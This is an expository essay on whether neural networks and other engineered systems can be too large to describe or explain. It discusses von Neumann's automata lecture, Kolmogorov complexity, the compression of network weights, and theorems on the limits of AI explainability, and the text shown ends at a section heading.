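# Can an engineered system be too large to describe in full, and does that prevent us from understanding it?

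## The question, and how von Neumann first put it

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output a label for the photograph or the first word of an answer. Instead of writing out the steps themselves, engineers choose an arrangement of simple units, fill it with adjustable numbers, and run an automatic procedure, called training, that changes those numbers until the outputs are right on a large collection of examples. Some of these networks play Go better than any human champion, but their makers cannot say how a network arrives at a move, even though they can inspect every number inside it.

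The difficulty, then, is that there are too many numbers, not that they are secret. This raises the questions of whether a machine can be too large to describe and whether its size would then keep people from understanding it. The mathematician John von Neumann raised both questions about the human brain in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, when the largest computers contained some 20,000 switching elements.

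### Parts, behaviour and origin

Each unit of a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. The result, which the unit passes on, is its activation. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters. For example, a unit might have weights 2 and −1 and a rule that turns any negative sum into zero. If it receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, and the activation is 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and the activation is 0. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change from one input to the next. Most of the arithmetic in a network is no harder than this, but a large network repeats it billions of times to produce a single word.

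One could describe such a machine by listing its parts, which for a network are the weights and the pattern of connections, by stating which output follows from each input, or by giving the training procedure and examples that produced it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, show how much these descriptions can differ. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects in photographs, and students learn to follow such code in an ordinary course. After training, the same network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording grant that the weights and the elementary operations amount to a complete description, but they report that nobody they know feels able to grasp how the processing works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it a strange paradox that researchers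 know the lowest level of a network to any precision they like, yet it is not obvious how to use that knowledge to predict or control the whole.

The training code is short because it does not include the photographs. Lillicrap and Kording stress that most of the information in a working network comes from its training examples, which record many particular facts about the world. They give the example of what an adult knows about balloons, such as that they are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No general principle would yield these facts. An account of how a network came about therefore has to include a large amount of data, even though the rules are short. Someone who understands the rules still does not know how the finished network tells a cat from a dog.

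A full list of a system's behaviour would be longer still. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, about 10²³⁶, and a full table of a network's responses to such pictures would need a line for each. But a table is only the crudest way to state a behaviour, and we can't tell from its length whether a short set of rules exists. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet Lillicrap and Kording give three rules that are enough for a player never to lose. For Go, they know of no compact way to express the value of a position, and writers of instructional books have long tried to find one without much success.

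### The length of the list of parts

No one could read the complete list of parts in the largest current networks. Suppose a network has a trillion weights and a computer stores each in two bytes, a common format. The file is then two trillion bytes, the same size as a plain text of two trillion characters. At six characters a word, counting the space, that is about 333 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 2,500 years to finish. If we instead print each weight as a decimal number and count it as one word, reading them all would take about 7,600 years.

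A trillion weights is a realistic number. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its model Kimi K3, which Lv (2026) puts at 2.8 trillion in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. At two bytes each, they would take about 7,100 years to read without a break. Someone who reads eight hours a day for sixty years gets through about 2.6 billion words, or 8 billion weights, which is a rough human limit. Many networks are smaller than that, but length is not the only obstacle to understanding them. Lillicrap and Kording observed in 2019 that even the small networks that recognise handwritten digits did not readily reduce to a form that people find readable.

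A complete description of a machine is a finite text from which someone with enough time could work out everything the machine does. The file of weights is a complete description if it comes with the wiring and the rules of arithmetic. An explanation is a description that a reader can use to answer questions about why or how the machine behaves as it does. It is faithful where it agrees with what the machine does, and completely faithful if it agrees on every input. The file of weights is completely faithful, but it is hardly an explanation for a human reader.

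### Why every finite machine has a description

Every finite digital machine has a complete description. It has a finite number of parts, and each part has a finite number of states, such as on and off. A fixed rule determines each part's next state from its present state and the inputs it receives. A list of the parts, connections and rules is therefore finite, and anyone who has it can start from a given input and work out, step by step, what the machine will do.

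The logician Alan Turing had given this argument an exact form in the 1930s, and von Neumann went through it in his lecture. Turing's machine is always in one of n states and reads one square of a paper tape at a time. Each square is either marked or blank. The current state and the square determine the next state, how the tape moves and what the machine writes on it. With n states and two kinds of square, a table of 2n lines specifies the machine. Turing also proved that one fixed machine, the universal machine, can read any such table and do whatever the machine it describes would do. Such a table is a complete description in a strong sense, because another machine can run it.

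The argument assumes that the parts are all-or-none. Von Neumann noted that relays and vacuum tubes are continuous devices that act as switches only under their normal operating conditions. He treated neurons as switches too, but called this a working hypothesis that was not yet settled. The assumption is much safer for a neural network on a computer, because each weight is stored as a finite string of bits. The text describes the machine in working order and leaves out hardware faults.

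It follows that, in absolute terms, no finite digital machine is too large to describe. "Too large to describe" means something only once we specify a maximum length, a language and a reader. The file of weights is too long to read in a lifetime, but very short compared with a table of 10²³⁶ responses.

Even for a tiny device, the length of a description depends on the language used. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, considers a device with two inputs over three moments. Each input is on or off at each moment, which gives six entries and 2⁶ = 64 possible records. One of his examples is a condition that 40 of these records meet. We can describe this condition by listing the 40 records or by writing an equivalent logical formula with three terms. A language that had a single word for the whole machine would need only that word to describe it. To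 prevent this, mathematicians fix a programming language in advance, and they call the length of the shortest program in that language that produces an object its Kolmogorov complexity.

The readers of a description differ even more than the languages it can be written in. A computer can read a 2-terabyte description from a disk in about 33 minutes, at a gigabyte a second, and then run it. Philosophers call a process opaque to someone who does not know all the steps that matter to its result, so the same process may be opaque to one reader and transparent to another.

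### From words to networks

Von Neumann came to the problem from the limits of the hardware of his day. At the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, a meeting on the brain and behaviour, he compared computers of about 10⁴ switching elements with a nervous system of about 10¹⁰ neurons. Two reasons for the gap were that components were bulky and unreliable. He called the third reason intellectual, because nobody had a proper logical theory of automata, his word for both machines and organisms. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, describes the subject as a synthesis of von Neumann's early interest in logic and his later work on computers, and regrets that von Neumann left so much of it unfinished.

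The most significant result von Neumann could report came from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) treated the neuron as a switch. In von Neumann's version, each neuron has a threshold of one or two. It fires one time step after it receives at least that many excitatory signals at once, unless an inhibitory signal arrives with them. He said plainly that real neurons are more complicated.

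An illusion of touch shows how McCulloch and Pitts get from a sentence to a network. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, and one that stays there produces only a feeling of cold. Suppose the skin has a heat receptor and a cold receptor. The person feels heat at time t if the heat receptor fired at t − 1, or if the cold receptor fired at t − 3 and did not fire at t − 2. The person feels cold at time t if the cold receptor fired at both t − 2 and t − 1. Four neurons are enough to realise this:

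- A relay neuron repeats the signal of the cold receptor one step late.
- A "stop" neuron takes an excitatory signal from the relay and an inhibitory one from the cold receptor, so that it fires only when the cold has just ended.
- A "heat" neuron with threshold one takes signals from the heat receptor and the stop neuron.
- A "cold" neuron with threshold two takes signals from the relay and the cold receptor.

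The same procedure works for any statement that combines firings at definite past times using "and", "or" and "not", so long as the statement does not require a neuron to fire when all its inputs have been silent. Conversely, McCulloch and Pitts derive a statement of this kind for every neuron in a network without loops. Von Neumann summarized the result more broadly, saying that some finite network can do anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. He took the converse to be obvious, and concluded that what can be described in this way is exactly what finite networks can do. He used this to answer people who held that no mechanism could perform certain functions of the nervous system. Once they have said exactly what such a function is, the theorem guarantees a mechanism that performs it.

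Taken literally, the summary is too strong. Kleene gives an easily stated condition that no finite network can detect, which is that an input has so far fired at the times 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on (the perfect squares) and at no other time. Suppose a network has a signal that is on exactly while this condition holds. Let the input fire at every square up to s² and then fall silent. The condition holds until the next square, (s + 1)², when the input fails to fire. So the signal must stay on for 2s steps and then go off. But the network has finitely many states, and while the input is silent each state determines the next. If 2s exceeds the number of states, some state occurs twice during those steps. The network then repeats the same cycle of states, all with the signal on, so the signal never goes off.

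McCulloch and Pitts had themselves noted that their networks match Turing's machines only when given a tape, which provides unlimited memory. Kleene restates their theorem for conditions on a fixed number of past moments, and in that form it holds. The correction affects only one direction of von Neumann's equivalence, since every finite network still has a description even though some descriptions have no matching finite network.

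### Triangles and "visual analogy"

Von Neumann saw two problems that the equivalence left open. One was whether the network for a given behaviour would fit inside the organism. The other was whether people can put every existing mode of behaviour completely and unambiguously into words.

Von Neumann had no doubt that any single piece of behaviour could be described. The description might be long, but denying that it was possible seemed to him "a form of logical mysticism". He was less sure about describing the whole repertoire, and his example was the recognition of triangles. It is easy to describe how an organism might classify every figure with three straight sides as a triangle. But people also see triangles when the sides are curved or incomplete, or when only some shading suggests the interior. Adding each of these cases makes the description longer. A full catalogue would be exceedingly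 long, and he suspected it would be indefinite at its boundaries, though he allowed that someone might manage to produce one.

Triangles, however, are a small fraction of the shapes that people recognise as alike, and likeness of shape is a tiny part of the general concept of analogy on which vision depends. Von Neumann thought that nobody would try to define that concept in any practical amount of space, and that there was no basis for saying whether the attempt would take thousands of volumes, millions, or some altogether impractical number. Perhaps the simplest way to say what a "visual analogy" is, and the only practical way, is to set out the connections of the visual brain. Such an object might "constitute the simplest description of itself", and describing it in ordinary or logical language might produce something longer and less manageable. Words can specify the wiring of a simple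 machine briefly, but he suggested that the wiring of an extremely complicated machine may be shorter than any description of it in words.

In von Neumann's argument, only the equivalence between statements and networks is a theorem, within the limits that Kleene made precise. He observed that the description of a triangle grows when it is written case by case, but a description that is long under one method can be short under another, as the three rules of tic-tac-toe show. The step to visual analogy is a conjecture, and he worded it as one, with phrases such as "perfectly possible" and "not at all unlikely". He gave no measure of length or simplicity. In support he said only that some results in modern logic pointed the same way, without naming them. The obvious candidates are theorems that Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, which show that a sufficiently rich formal language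 cannot define truth for its own sentences. These theorems imply that a full account of such a language needs concepts from outside it, but they set no minimum length for that account.

The conjecture also combines two claims, that no account in words of what the visual brain does is shorter than its wiring diagram, and that the diagram itself cannot be shortened. The first could be true even if the second is false, for instance if much of the wiring repeats a pattern that has to be stated only once. Later in the same lecture, von Neumann remarked that genes probably contain general cues rather than a complete description of the organism. Lillicrap and Kording put the information in human DNA at no more than 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte, much of it redundant. That figure excludes what a brain learns after birth, which they expect to be hard to compress.

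In the discussion after the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked whether there was a catch in the talk of putting things into words. Von Neumann replied that the difficulty was doing so in a reasonable number of words, such as a person could read in a lifetime. He thought that describing everything the nervous system outwardly does might take only ten or twenty years. But he expected the network constructed from that description, by the method of McCulloch and Pitts, to be much larger than the brain and possibly too large for the physical universe.

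This is in tension with the lecture, according to which a verbal account of vision alone might be larger than the visual brain. Kleene's proof at least shows how a manageable description can lead to an enormous network. His general construction assigns a separate neuron to every record that meets the condition, so the three-term formula would need 40 neurons for its 40 records, unless someone found a design that used fewer. The printed discussion gives both estimates without reconciling them.

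McCulloch, who was present, pointed to a different gap. The theory proves that some network can perform an operation, but one still needs the wiring diagram to know how a particular brain performs it. In 1943 McCulloch and Pitts had written that a specification of the net would contribute all that psychology could achieve. Trained networks test that claim, because their makers have the full specification. Lillicrap and Kording describe a failure to grasp how these networks process information, which counts against the claim, at least if psychology seeks explanations as well as the predictions one gets by running the machine.

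### The theory that von Neumann hoped for

Von Neumann still believed that highly complicated automata called for a new theory, logical in essence, and he did not conclude that the brain was beyond understanding. He said this theory would differ from existing formal logic in two ways. Formal logic is concerned only with whether a result follows in a finite number of steps, however many, but the new theory would have to take the number of steps into account. It would also have to allow each operation a small probability of failure, since real components sometimes fail. He expected the theory to resemble thermodynamics, the branch of physics that comes nearest to measuring information, more than the rigid combinatorics of logic.

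Von Neumann also thought that logic might have to change to suit neurology more than the reverse. Shannon reports that he took this idea further in lectures he prepared near the end of his life but was unable to deliver. In them he suggested that the brain may compute in a language structured differently from written logic and mathematics, which would then be a secondary language built on top of it. If so, some of the difficulty of describing visual analogy comes from the language we use, and a better language might reduce it. Lillicrap and Kording raise the same possibility for artificial networks. They suggest that an intermediate language might let people write down directly what a trained network does, and even construct one without training, though in 2019 they knew of no such language.

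In the lecture, von Neumann thought it unlikely that anyone could build automata much more complex than those of 1948 without a very advanced theory of automata and information. This forecast has fared badly because engineers can now build such systems by training them. They need to know how to adjust the weights, but they don't need a theory of how the adjusted weights produce the system's behaviour. As a result, the predicament he imagined for the visual brain has arisen for artefacts, except that we have a complete record of their wiring.

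*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of networks that recognise images, returns to von Neumann's question. It asks whether a description of how vision works must include all of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train such networks. The review leans towards a more compact description. Some training methods yield networks that perform equally well with a fraction of the weights, and in one study researchers could predict as many as 95 per cent of a model's weights from the remaining 5 per cent. Such networks can be described more simply than by listing every weight. But the saving is modest beside the size of the largest models, since a file of a trillion weights, cut to a twentieth, would still take about 127 years to read.

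## Shortest descriptions and incompressible objects

Von Neumann suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might be its own simplest description, but he had no measure of simplicity. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at one, now called Kolmogorov complexity. It lets us ask precisely whether a network's file of weights has a shorter description. Sometimes we can show that it does by finding one, but nobody can prove that a file of that size has no shorter description.

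### The shortest program

Computers store every digital object as a string of bits, so it is enough to define the measure for strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. The string that repeats 01 a million times is two million bits long, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is perhaps a few hundred bits. Unless a record of two million coin tosses happens to follow a pattern, any program that prints it has to contain the whole record, so the program is about as long as the record. A string is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than itself.

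The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. We can turn the shortest program for x in language B into a program in language A by writing an interpreter for B in A, c bits long, and putting the B program after it. So K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c, where c is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. The complexities of a string in any two general-purpose languages therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, a result called the invariance theorem. If the interpreter takes a million bits, the choice of language can greatly change the complexity of a thousand-bit string, but it hardly matters for a file of a trillion 16-bit weights, or 16 trillion bits. The theorem also covers a language that has a single word for a whole machine. An interpreter for that language would have to contain the machine's description,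 so the description's length moves from the program into the constant.

### Most strings have no shorter description

Counting the available programs shows that most strings are incompressible. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one of them by more than 10 bits, we need a program of at most n − 11 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 such programs. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. For n = 20, there are 1,048,576 strings and only 1,023 programs of nine bits or fewer. Fewer than one string in 10³⁰ can be shortened by more than 100 bits.

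The proof holds for any programming language and any method of compression. It also confirms part of von Neumann's guess, because almost every object of a given size is its own simplest description. But the proof concerns strings picked at random, and a trained network's weights are not picked that way. A network with weights set by coin tosses would be useless. Training produces very unusual files, and some of them may belong to the tiny minority that can be compressed.

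### Why nobody can compute the shortest length

No program can compute the complexity of every string. The reason comes from a puzzle that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. The puzzle concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". Such a number must exist, because only finitely many phrases are that short. But the quoted phrase has 57 letters and seems to define it.

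In ordinary English, the paradox depends on the vague word "definable". Kolmogorov complexity replaces that word with an exact measure, which turns the paradox into a proof that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose a program M, 50,000 bits long, could do so. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, applies M to each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program would consist of M, a few instructions and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write, so it would be well under 100,000 bits long. Yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction, so M cannot exist. The same argument rules out a longer M, because we could replace the million with a larger number, which adds only a few bits.

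We can still approach K(x) from above. We run all the programs shorter than the shortest one known to print x side by side, and whenever one of them prints x, its length becomes the new upper limit. Some of these programs will never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones. A program that is still running might yet print x, so we never know that we have found the shortest.

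Lower limits are even harder to obtain. In 1974 Chaitin applied the same trick to proofs. He imagined a program that searches all proofs in a given formal system for one showing that some string has high complexity, and then prints that string. He concluded that each such system has a constant L, and that the system contains no proof that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that L is often no more than a few thousand, whereas the largest AI models hold terabytes. So even if a file of weights has no description shorter than itself, nobody can prove it. A claim that a given network is incompressible has to rest on probability, on some restriction on the kind of description allowed, or on repeated failure to compress it.

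### The case that capable networks resist compression

Lillicrap and Kording rely on evidence of the last kind. They contrast tic-tac-toe and its three rules with Go, where they suggest that the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones would still improve play considerably. They argue that a system that can do the range of things people do, including playing Go and recognising objects, should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go. They cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of object, and suppose that people may know megabytes of information about each. Much of this is irregular detail, like the facts about balloons. A working model of such a world must contain this detail, and will tend to perform badly if it leaves much of it out.

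They also consider whether a short summary could replace the full description, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. This works for a gas because its atoms are all alike and keep no long record of their past. But each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life. They allow that a rough summary could still help predict some things, such as how the eyes will move.

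The number of possible games does not determine the length of the best strategy, which weakens part of their case for Go. They attribute the lack of a compact account at least partly to the number of possible games, which they put at more than 10 to the power 10⁴⁸, or about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ if one counts only reasonably probable ones. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The number of possible games grows without limit as the heaps get larger, but perfect play still needs only one rule: write the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and move so as to leave an even number of 1s in every column.

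Perfect play at Go also has a short description. Under rules that forbid repeating a position, every game must end, so a program of a page or two could play perfectly by trying every possible continuation. Perfect Go is therefore simple in Kolmogorov's sense. But the program would never finish choosing its first move on any real computer, and we lack a description that is both short and quick to use.

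### The training recipe as a description

Networks that learn Go through self-play are a clearer example, because engineers have actually run their short description. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that starts with the rules of a game and random weights. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search procedure uses these numbers to choose moves while the program plays against itself. After each game, training adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network then plays the next games. The process uses no human games. In a 100-game Go match, AlphaZero won 60 to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero,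 an earlier DeepMind program, that had been trained for three days.

The rules of Go, the search procedure, the layout of the network, the training rule and a few settings fit into some pages of code. The only other thing needed is randomness, which a computer can produce from a seed, a short number that fixes every "random" choice in advance. Twenty thousand characters of code come to 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, while the weights hold megabytes of information, as Finzi and colleagues observe. Since anyone with the code and the seed can regenerate the weights, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most the combined length of the code and the seed, plus a fixed amount for the software libraries the code uses.

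This works only if engineers can repeat the run exactly. When thousands of processors work at once, the order in which games arrive and rounded numbers are added can vary from run to run, and small differences grow. Repeating an ordinary run therefore produces a different network of about the same strength. To recover the same weights, engineers must fix the order of events or add a log of it to the description. The later networks of KataGo, an open-source Go program, need a long log because volunteers' computers generated many of the games.

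The recipe is short, but running it takes an enormous amount of computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games and another 64 to train the network, for 700,000 training steps. The Go network took eight hours to complete the first 165,000 steps. At that pace, the full run would take about 34 hours, or more than 19 years if a single processor had to generate all the games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reduced the computation about fiftyfold with KataGo, which overtook a strong rival program after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. The added efficiency went into stronger play as well as less computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a later KataGo network took at least 15,881 processor-days, or 43 years on one processor.

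The recipe for a language model is not a shorter description than its weights, because the recipe includes the text the model learned from. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and lists the size of that text as about 7 terabytes. That figure seems low, since it allows less than half a byte per token, but even so the text is more than 200 times as long as the weights. The weights are therefore the shorter description, which agrees with Lillicrap and Kording's argument about irregular detail. Their argument applies much better to a model of the world's text than to a model that plays Go.

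### Weighing length against running time

Kolmogorov's measure treats the Go recipe and the Go weights as equivalent because it ignores the time needed to produce the weights from the recipe, which matters to any real reader. The simplest fix is to set a time limit. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, and it becomes Kolmogorov's measure when we remove the limit. For a Go network, Kᵗ may be megabytes if t allows only enough time to copy out a file, but it drops to the length of the recipe if t allows a full training run.

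Leonid Levin proposed combining a program's length and running time by adding the logarithm of the time to the length and taking the smallest total. Running time adds very little to this total. A computation of 10²⁴ steps adds 80 bits, and one of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which no machine could ever complete, adds 332. A fixed limit on running time is more informative about what a reader can do. A person doing one multiplication a second for sixty years without a break would complete about 1.9 billion. A large network uses more than that to produce a single word, so even its file of weights is a description that nobody could use by hand in a lifetime.

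A short description that runs quickly may still be impossible to find. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that expand a short secret key into a long string that looks random. The key and the generator together are a short, fast description of the string. But if these generators work as intended, which is a standard but unproved assumption, no efficient procedure can tell the string from a truly random one without the key. The same problem applies to a small extent to trained networks, because their starting weights usually come from a pseudorandom generator and a seed. Failure to compress a file is therefore weak evidence that it has no short description.

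Finzi and colleagues built these limits into a new measure. They start from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the account of some data that makes the total of two lengths as small as possible: the length of the account, and the length of whatever the account leaves unexplained. To this they add a time limit T, so that the account must be a program P that can assign a probability to any possible data within T steps. Data with probability p take log₂(1/p) bits to specify once we have the program, so P should minimise

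|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program and X stands for the data. They call the first term of the minimum the epiplexity of the data, short for epistemic complexity. It measures the structure that a reader with limited time can extract. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that reader.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. A few lines of code can describe any such rule, so all of them are simple by Kolmogorov's measure. They trained language models to predict the state of the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, as if the result were noise. Under rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training. Only rule 54 had high epiplexity.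 Self-play at Go presumably resembles rule 54, since a short set of rules produces a great deal of structure that takes long computation to uncover.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks, and a better method of training or encoding could give a lower figure. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, they prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they guarantee is only logarithmic in the size of the data. They acknowledge that this is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

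### How far real networks have been compressed

A compressed file puts an upper limit on the complexity of whatever it reproduces, and lossless compression reproduces the original file exactly. The common two-byte format divides each weight into one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and seven for the finer digits. According to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), the sign and the digits are close to random, but only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. Giving common exponents shorter codes than rare ones reduces the eight bits to about 2.6 on average. *ZipServ* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for other models and calculates that the file could be about 1.5 times smaller. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports 11 to 12 bits of information per 16-bit weight in models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights.

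The figure from Tan and colleagues is a lower bound only for codes that encode each weight separately, using no information except how often each value occurs. They present it as a lower bound for any lossless code, but a repeatable Go training run is a counterexample. Its weights could have the same mix of values, and the recipe would still reproduce them from a far shorter text.

Lossy compression saves more space, but it describes a different network that behaves similarly. The most common method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few values, 16 at four bits and four at two bits. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, report that the best methods lose almost no performance at four bits. At two bits, methods that round each weight separately after training drop to guessing level, about 29 per cent on a set of question-answering tests. Replacing each small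 group of weights with the nearest entry in a shared table restores much of the lost performance. With this and some further training, the two-bit models scored 63 to 68 per cent, against 71 to 73 for the originals. Losses varied more on tasks where a model has to write out reasoning or code, with one small model keeping only 51 per cent of its original score and a larger one keeping all of it.

Other methods remove weights (pruning) or train a smaller network to imitate a larger one (distillation). *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, by Blier and Ollivier, collects results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Pruning, quantisation and retraining together cut the weights from 428 million bits to 14 million with no loss of accuracy. For the harder ImageNet photographs, Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that distillation could not readily shrink networks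 below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. They added that people could not understand even these reduced networks in any meaningful sense.

Blier and Ollivier encoded the training run instead of the weights. In their scheme, Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 photographs and the training code, but only Alice has the labels. An untrained network gives each class a probability of one in ten, so each of the first labels takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits to send. Both then train the network on the labels sent so far, and its predictions improve. A label to which the network gives a probability of 99 per cent takes only 0.015 bits. Sending all the labels this way took 45,300 bits, against 166,000 without a network. Bob can now train on the full set and obtain the same network as Alice, so the message also describes the network, and it is more than 9,000 times shorter than the 428 million bits above.

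The saving depends on Bob already having the photographs. In raw form they take about 1.2 billion bits, nearly three times as much as the weights, so a reader who starts with nothing is no better off than with a language model's recipe. It was also unclear for some years how much of the message described the network and how much described the labels. The usual estimate of the network's share is the length of the message minus the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob had the finished network from the start. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the argument for this estimate was only heuristic, because every bit of the message encodes a label and none is set aside for the weights. They prove that the difference does, on average, limit the description length of the weights, provided that the network fits its training labels almost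 perfectly. Image classifiers often meet this condition, but language models that see each text once do not, because nobody can predict most words with near certainty.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid sending the text itself. A "student" network generates candidate samples of text, using random numbers that sender and receiver can both reproduce. The sender also has a "teacher", a network trained on real text, and uses it to select one candidate so that the selected samples have the same statistics as the teacher's own output. The message contains only the number of the selected candidate, and the sender's and receiver's copies of the student then both train on that text. When the student and teacher have nearly the same distribution, almost any candidate will do and the number is short. In general, its length in bits is about the Kullback–Leibler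 divergence between them, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, the whole message came to roughly one bit per weight, and larger models needed fewer bits per weight. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with equal performance, the larger ones also needed fewer bits in total. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a network has learned. At one bit per weight, a network of a trillion weights would still need 125 gigabytes, which as plain text would take about eight lifetimes to read.

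The message describes the student exactly but the teacher only approximately. Decoding it takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Encoding can take far longer, so Qiu and colleagues calculated the lengths of their messages without sending any. The students' true complexity may be lower than these lengths, because each message also includes information that the student learned early and later forgot.

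### How much a weight can hold

All of these figures are upper limits. To find a lower limit, Morris and colleagues trained language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. They measured how many bits each model saved when encoding its training data, and increased the amount of data until the saving stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average saving only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

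For these models, the result implies that the weights have no very short description. A short program can reproduce the random data from the weights and the bits still needed to encode the data once the weights are known. By the counting argument, the data almost certainly have no description appreciably shorter than themselves, so the weights almost certainly have none much shorter than the number of bits they save. Chaitin's theorem does not rule this out, because it limits what can be proved about a particular string, and this conclusion is only overwhelmingly probable. But the argument applies only to networks filled with random data. For other networks, 3.6 bits is an estimate of what a weight could hold, and the Go recipe shows how short a network's description may be.

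The estimate also varies with the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment where networks memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier work that used invented facts and found about 2 bits per weight.

Li's study comes closest to a test of the claim about irregular detail. It uses 1,400 questions about facts that range from familiar to very obscure, such as the year in which a little-known institution was founded. If the plausible range is 500 years, the answer takes about 9 bits, and a model can't work it out by reasoning. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. They do much better on tests of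 reasoning, where Li notes that a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023.

This supports Lillicrap and Kording's claim about facts, though Li chose the questions because their answers cannot be derived, and the results do not show what share of a network's weights holds such facts. It gives much less support to the idea that general ability must be equally hard to compress. Reasoning skill has been fitting into fewer and fewer weights, and it is the part of a network's behaviour that most needs explaining, since explaining a stored date takes little more than finding where it is stored.

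## Proofs that a short explanation of a capable AI system must be unfaithful

Nobody can prove that a particular file of weights has no shorter description. But it may be possible to prove that if a system does something complicated and does it well, any explanation short enough for a person to understand must be wrong somewhere. Two recent papers argue for claims like this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their central theorems are sound, but they imply much less about real systems than the papers conclude.

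### An explanation as a simpler function

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures simplicity by K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g, and counts g as interpretable if K(g) is at most some limit k. On this definition, an explanation of a program that approves loans is a simpler program that approves loans, perhaps a rule about income and debt. A true statement such as "the program ignores the applicant's age" doesn't count as an explanation, because it doesn't determine who gets a loan.

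Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation whose complexity (the length of the shortest program that computes it) is below the system's by more than a fixed constant must give a different output from the system on at least one input. Suppose the shortest program for the system is a million bits long and the shortest program for the explanation is a thousand. If the two agreed on every input, the thousand-bit program would also compute the system's outputs, so the system's shortest program could not be a million bits long.

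The theorem amounts to saying that no completely faithful description of a function is shorter than the shortest one. This follows almost directly from the definition of K(f), which depends only on which output goes with which input. Two functions that agree on every input therefore have the same complexity, and the theorem doesn't need its constant.

To apply the theorem to a network, we need to know K(f), but the size of the weights file gives only an upper limit on it. For instance, if the training run for a Go-playing network is repeatable, its code and seed are a complete description of the network and are far shorter than the weights. For that network, the theorem rules out only completely faithful explanations that are shorter than the code and seed.

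### How often the simpler function is wrong

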